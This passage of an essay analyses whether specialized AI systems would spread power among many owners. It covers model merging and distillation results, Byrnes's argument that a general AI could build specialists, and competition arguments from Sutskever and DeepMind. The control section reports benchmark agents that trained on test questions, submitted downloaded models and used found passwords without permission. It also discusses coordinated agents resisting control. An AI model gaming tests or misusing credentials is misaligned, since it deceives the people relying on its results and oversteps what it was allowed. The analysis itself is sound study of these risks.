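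| Independent systems | A drug-design AI and a litigation AI from rival firms | Each system's owner, or the system itself |

Specialized AI systems spread power only if they are independent, and we can't predict from the no-free-lunch theorems whether they will be. Suppose program A is the best at chess and program B is the best at predicting protein shapes. A third program could check whether its input is a chess position, then run A if it is and B if it isn't. It would match the best specialist on both tasks, and its average performance over all possible problems would be the same as any other program's. The theorems are equally consistent with two firms selling A and B separately.

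Limits on parameters and compute don't determine whether specialized skills will be split among many separate AI systems either. Ten specialists take up the same amount of memory whether one company runs them all or ten companies run one each. Each task's share of a fixed energy supply also doesn't depend on the number of owners. A limit would force the specialists to have different owners only if nobody could afford all of them, which depends on how money is distributed.

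Goldfeder and colleagues allow for a single system, since they make an exception for a generalist that "internally recovers specialization". They also recommend combining specialists, where necessary, into systems in which engineers design how the specialists coordinate. A company could follow this advice and end up with one system that does everything. Goldfeder and colleagues do want AI research to become more diverse, because they think the dominance of one architecture slows progress, but this recommendation doesn't follow from the theorem.

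### Turning specialists back into one model

Specialists can also be a stage in making a generalist. After pre-training its V4 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek made separate specialists for subjects such as mathematics and coding, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained them with fine-tuning and then *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers. Finally, it used more than ten of these specialists to train a single model.

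The method is called *on-policy distillation*. The single model writes an answer, and the specialist in that subject calculates the probability of each possible next token at each point in the answer. Training then moves the single model's probabilities toward the specialist's.

Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, measured how much skill is lost when specialists are combined into one model. They started with five specialists trained from the same 30-billion-parameter model, which can process images as well as text. To combine them, they calculated how much each specialist's training had changed each parameter, and added a fifth of each change to the original value. For example, if two specialists had changed a parameter by +0.10 and −0.05 and the other three had left it alone, the combined model's parameter would change by +0.01. They also dropped some of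 the changes at random and enlarged the rest to compensate. They then briefly trained the combined model by distillation from the same five specialists.

| Field | Score of its specialist | Score of the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| General questions about images | 66.4 | 64.9 |
| Documents and charts | 79.6 | 77.8 |
| Finding items on a computer screen | 79.7 | 78.3 |
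| Understanding physical scenes | 56.0 | 57.1 |
| Average | 70.9 | 69.8 |

The specialist is ahead in four of the five fields, as premise 5 predicts, but by less than two points each time. The combined model is no bigger than any of the specialists. For most customers, one model that is nearly as good at everything would be more convenient than five specialists.

This kind of merging requires the specialists' parameters, and it works because they all come from the same base model. A company can therefore easily merge its own specialists, but not a rival's if the rival keeps its parameters secret. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes an even simpler way to fuse two such specialists. Each specialist processes its own correct answers once, and then solving a set of linear equations gives the parameters of each layer of the fused model.

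### An AI that builds what it lacks

Richards doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother. Byrnes replies in *Response to Blake Richards* by considering an AI that builds one system for folding proteins, another for managing traffic, and so on. It is much less obvious that no AI could do that.

Byrnes thinks Richards is picturing a fancier GPT or AlphaFold, which can do only what its training prepared it for. An AI as general as a competent person would instead download AlphaFold, or try to invent it if it didn't exist.

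Byrnes's main example is the young mathematician John von Neumann. Given all the relevant literature, a compute cluster and 30 years, von Neumann might be able to build a first-rate protein-folding program. With a robotics lab and money for technicians, he might build a robot traffic guard. Byrnes says only "maybe" to both, but he doesn't find either outlandish.

The argument depends on distinguishing two levels of skill. Folding proteins has almost nothing in common with directing traffic, but the "upstream" work of figuring out what kind of system would solve each problem, and then building it, is similar. Byrnes suggests asking the founder of any successful startup to list everything they have had to figure out.

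General models can already do some of this upstream work. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a system that receives a dataset and a goal in ordinary language, then writes its own tests and runs experiments on a cluster of chips. In *Morpheus.AI* (2026), language models built simulations of living tissue. Without human help, they wrote each simulation, compared its output with laboratory data and revised it until the two matched, as a scientist normally would. One of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, simulated how a human embryo implants in the womb, for which nobody had published a simulation of this kind.

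### Cost and time

Byrnes's reply shows that a general AI could gain a specialist's abilities by building a specialist, without having those abilities itself. But building one may be too expensive or too slow.

An AI can usually get an existing specialized program for little money. Building a new one makes sense if the AI will use it often enough to recover the cost. GPT-5.6-Sol spends about 37 cents on a chess move. If it could build its own chess program for $10,000, and the program cost almost nothing to run, it would recover the cost after about 27,000 moves, or 680 games. For a single game, choosing its own moves or downloading Stockfish would be cheaper.

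*EurekAgent* (2026) reports that one general system set new records in mathematics, machine learning and writing fast code for AI chips. The system's record for packing 26 circles cost less than $11 in language model fees.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether general-purpose AI systems can build specialized ones. An AI agent gets ten hours and one high-end chip to train a small language model, which has only been through pre-training, to do as well as possible on a target such as mathematics problems or medical questions. In the original version of the paper, the best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the general-purpose versions that the small models' developers had released. The conference version reports 27.9% for the best agent.

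By November 2026, the best score had risen to 39.0%, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026). The comparison leaves out GPT-6 Astra and later models, so the true record may be higher. The average also hides large differences between targets:

| Target | Developers' released models | Models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Models trained by TrainExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling other software correctly | 85.0% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
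| Grade-school mathematics | 87.0% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 29.2% | 7.5% | 11.4% |

Given one chip and ten hours, the agents built specialists that beat the released generalists at calling software but were far behind them at competition mathematics. The generalists' developers didn't have those limits, so the test shows only what a generalist can build with little time and computing power.

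If the work is urgent, time is a more serious problem than money. Thirty years is too long to wait for a protein program during an epidemic. Byrnes expects AI to think much faster than people. Computer chips are about 10 million times as fast as the brain, so even if the AI used them 100,000 times less skillfully, it would think 100 times as fast. Thirty years of thought would then take about 110 days. But laboratory experiments and construction wouldn't speed up by the same factor, and AlphaFold depended on protein structures that scientists had already measured. Whoever already has a specialist may keep the lead for years where skill comes mainly from slow experience with the physical world.

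### Whether the builder stays in control

If an AI builds a program like AlphaFold, it doesn't have to worry about the program's loyalty, because all the program does is predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Byrnes also considers a harder case, in which an AI modeled on von Neumann might be hopeless at writing advertising copy. It could train a second AI, modeled on the advertising executive David Ogilvy, and ask it for help. The second AI would be as general as a person and might have aims of its own.

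Byrnes explains elsewhere in the same essay that this is dangerous because a learning algorithm can pursue almost any goal, depending on what its training rewards. AlphaZero learns to win at chess, but with a different reward it would learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. So a builder can give a system the right skills but the wrong aims. Byrnes says nobody has a good technical plan for preventing human-level AI from getting out of control. He is writing about human builders, but an AI builder would have to solve the same problem.

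People may also fail to control the builder. In PostTrainBench, some agents got better scores by breaking the rules of the task. They trained their models on the test questions, submitted ready-made models they had downloaded, or generated training data without permission using passwords they had found. An agent that builds specialists for a company could do the same.

This gives an AI that wants to stay in charge a reason to build narrow tools instead of other general agents. If it builds general agents anyway and loses control of them, there could be many independent AIs with different specialties, even though one company made them all.

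### Whether a society of specialists is one AI

In the interview, Richards compared a collection of specialized AIs to human society, which is good at both art and science because some people specialize in each. He wondered to what extent anyone would call such a collection an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Byrnes answers, "Yes I would absolutely 100% call that an AGI". He considers the standard case of general intelligence to be an AI that calls on other systems as needed and builds new ones when those aren't good enough.

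Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's reply to Chollet that whether a set of computers is running a hundred agents or one makes little practical difference to an outside observer, provided the whole behaves coherently and pursues goals.

A collection of specialists can have general ability without being coherent enough to count as a single agent. Human society, for example, has nearly every skill that any person has, yet its members fight wars and sue each other. Byrnes describes one AI that directs the others, but nobody directs the society Richards describes.

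One sign that a collection of specialists is acting as a single system is that when two of them need the same computer chips, a coordinator can assign the chips to one and the other accepts this. If they have to bargain, bid or fight for the chips, power is divided between them.

### When specialization would spread power

Specialists lead to a multipolar world only if different people or systems control them and each owner's skills or data are hard for rivals to copy. If every company could copy every specialist, the companies would all end up with much the same skills. Power might still be spread among them, but specialization wouldn't be the reason.

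Keeping a model's parameters secret stops rivals from merging it into their own models, but they can still train on its answers. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a method that asks a strong model for a brief solution to a problem, asks it to expand on that solution, and then trains another model on the text. The method needs neither the strong model's parameters nor its hidden reasoning. Private data, such as a hospital's scans, are harder to copy because each answer reveals only a little about them.

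The owners must also depend on trading with each other, and they can gain from trade without depending on it. Suppose each new drug requires one design and one legal filing. In an hour, company A's AI can produce ten designs or ten filings, while company B's can produce one design or five filings. Each company has 100 hours of computing time.

Working alone, A can complete 500 drugs and B can complete 83. If they trade, B makes 500 filings while A makes 750 designs and 250 filings, so together they complete 750 drugs. Both can gain, even though A is better at everything. But B has little power over A, because A can still complete 500 drugs if B stops trading. Specialization spreads power only when it makes one system depend on another, as it would if A couldn't produce filings at all. A would then complete no drugs without B, and B could demand a great deal in return.

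### Sutskever on competition

Two arguments from late 2025 give reasons to expect many specialized AIs without relying on the no-free-lunch theorems. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, made one of them in a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Sutskever expects future AI to learn on the job, as people do. A newly released superintelligence would be like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked why the first company to build such a learner wouldn't keep all the benefits. Sutskever answered that other companies would produce something similar after a while, as they have so far, and prices would fall. The companies would then compete by specializing. One might be much better at some complicated area of business, and another at litigation.

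In this account, a company's accumulated learning protects its specialty. The company has used a great deal of compute and experience to become excellent at one thing, and a rival would rather not repeat the effort. The argument holds only if general methods spread quickly between companies while experience spreads slowly. Sutskever's explanation of why current models are so alike fits this. He says they all go through pre-training on the same data and start to differ only in later training, which each company designs for itself.

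Patel objected that a single company could run many copies of its learner and have a different copy learn each job in the economy. Sutskever called this "a valid argument", but said his strong intuition was that things wouldn't go that way. Patel had also pointed out earlier that the copies could pool what they learned, which people can't do. The results from DeepSeek and from Chang and colleagues strengthen this objection because they show a simple form of pooling that works best for a company that owns all the specialists.

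Accumulated learning may also protect a specialty less than Sutskever expects. Suppose a company has spent $2 billion on mastering litigation. A rival that would also have to spend $2 billion might stay out, especially if its entry would push prices down. But if the rival's AI already has half the necessary skills from other work, the cost falls to $1 billion, and if compute then becomes half as expensive, it falls to $500 million. The specialty is protected from newcomers only while the remaining learning costs more than they could expect to earn.

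Sutskever could reply in two ways. He thinks several companies will most likely create such AIs at roughly the same time, so no one will have a long head start. He also expects diminishing returns from copies of the same mind, since people who think differently are more useful to each other. Both points make a monopoly less likely, but simultaneous development would spread power even if every company's AI were a generalist. Sutskever also told Patel that he was describing "the good world", so his account is partly about how things could go well.

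### Google DeepMind on patchwork AGI

The other argument is about cost. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that AGI (AI that can do any task people routinely do) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills. The network would be general, though no single agent in it would be.

For example, several agents could together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts figures from the documents, and a fourth writes code to analyze trends. Agents might also buy skills from each other on a market. Shared communication standards would make such a market easier to create, and high deployment costs would delay it.

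Tomašev and colleagues argue that such networks will grow because the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialist might still cost slightly less. Premise 5 makes a different claim, that specialists win because they do the work better.

The strongest objection is that cheap specialists needn't have separate owners. The four agents in the example could all be copies of one company's model with different tools and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents may be copies of a single base model, and count this as an advantage because it makes them easier to coordinate. A company can sell both an expensive generalist and a range of small specialists made from it, so the cost argument is a reason to expect many agents but not many separate owners.

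Handing a task to a separate agent also adds work, so a specialist is more efficient only if it saves more work than the handover adds. For example, chatbots have often used a separate small model for minor jobs, such as deciding whether a question requires a web search, but the small model has to process the whole conversation again first. DeepSeek moved these jobs back to its main model, which has already processed the conversation. This avoided the repeated work and the need to maintain a second model.

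The paper's case for a patchwork also depends on how limited single models are. As evidence, it cites a finding that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person more than three hours. A year later, the strongest models often complete tasks that take a skilled person a whole day. If single models keep improving at this rate, one may become general before any network does.

A patchwork might not stay decentralized, either. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the transition to AGI could be sudden if someone introduced a coordinator that was better at assigning tasks to the right agents across the network. A well-coordinated group could then outcompete the rest of the market and use its resources to resist control. They propose tying every agent to a legal owner and limiting how much power and compute any agent, group or owner can accumulate. Such limits would hardly be necessary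 if specialization alone kept power dispersed.
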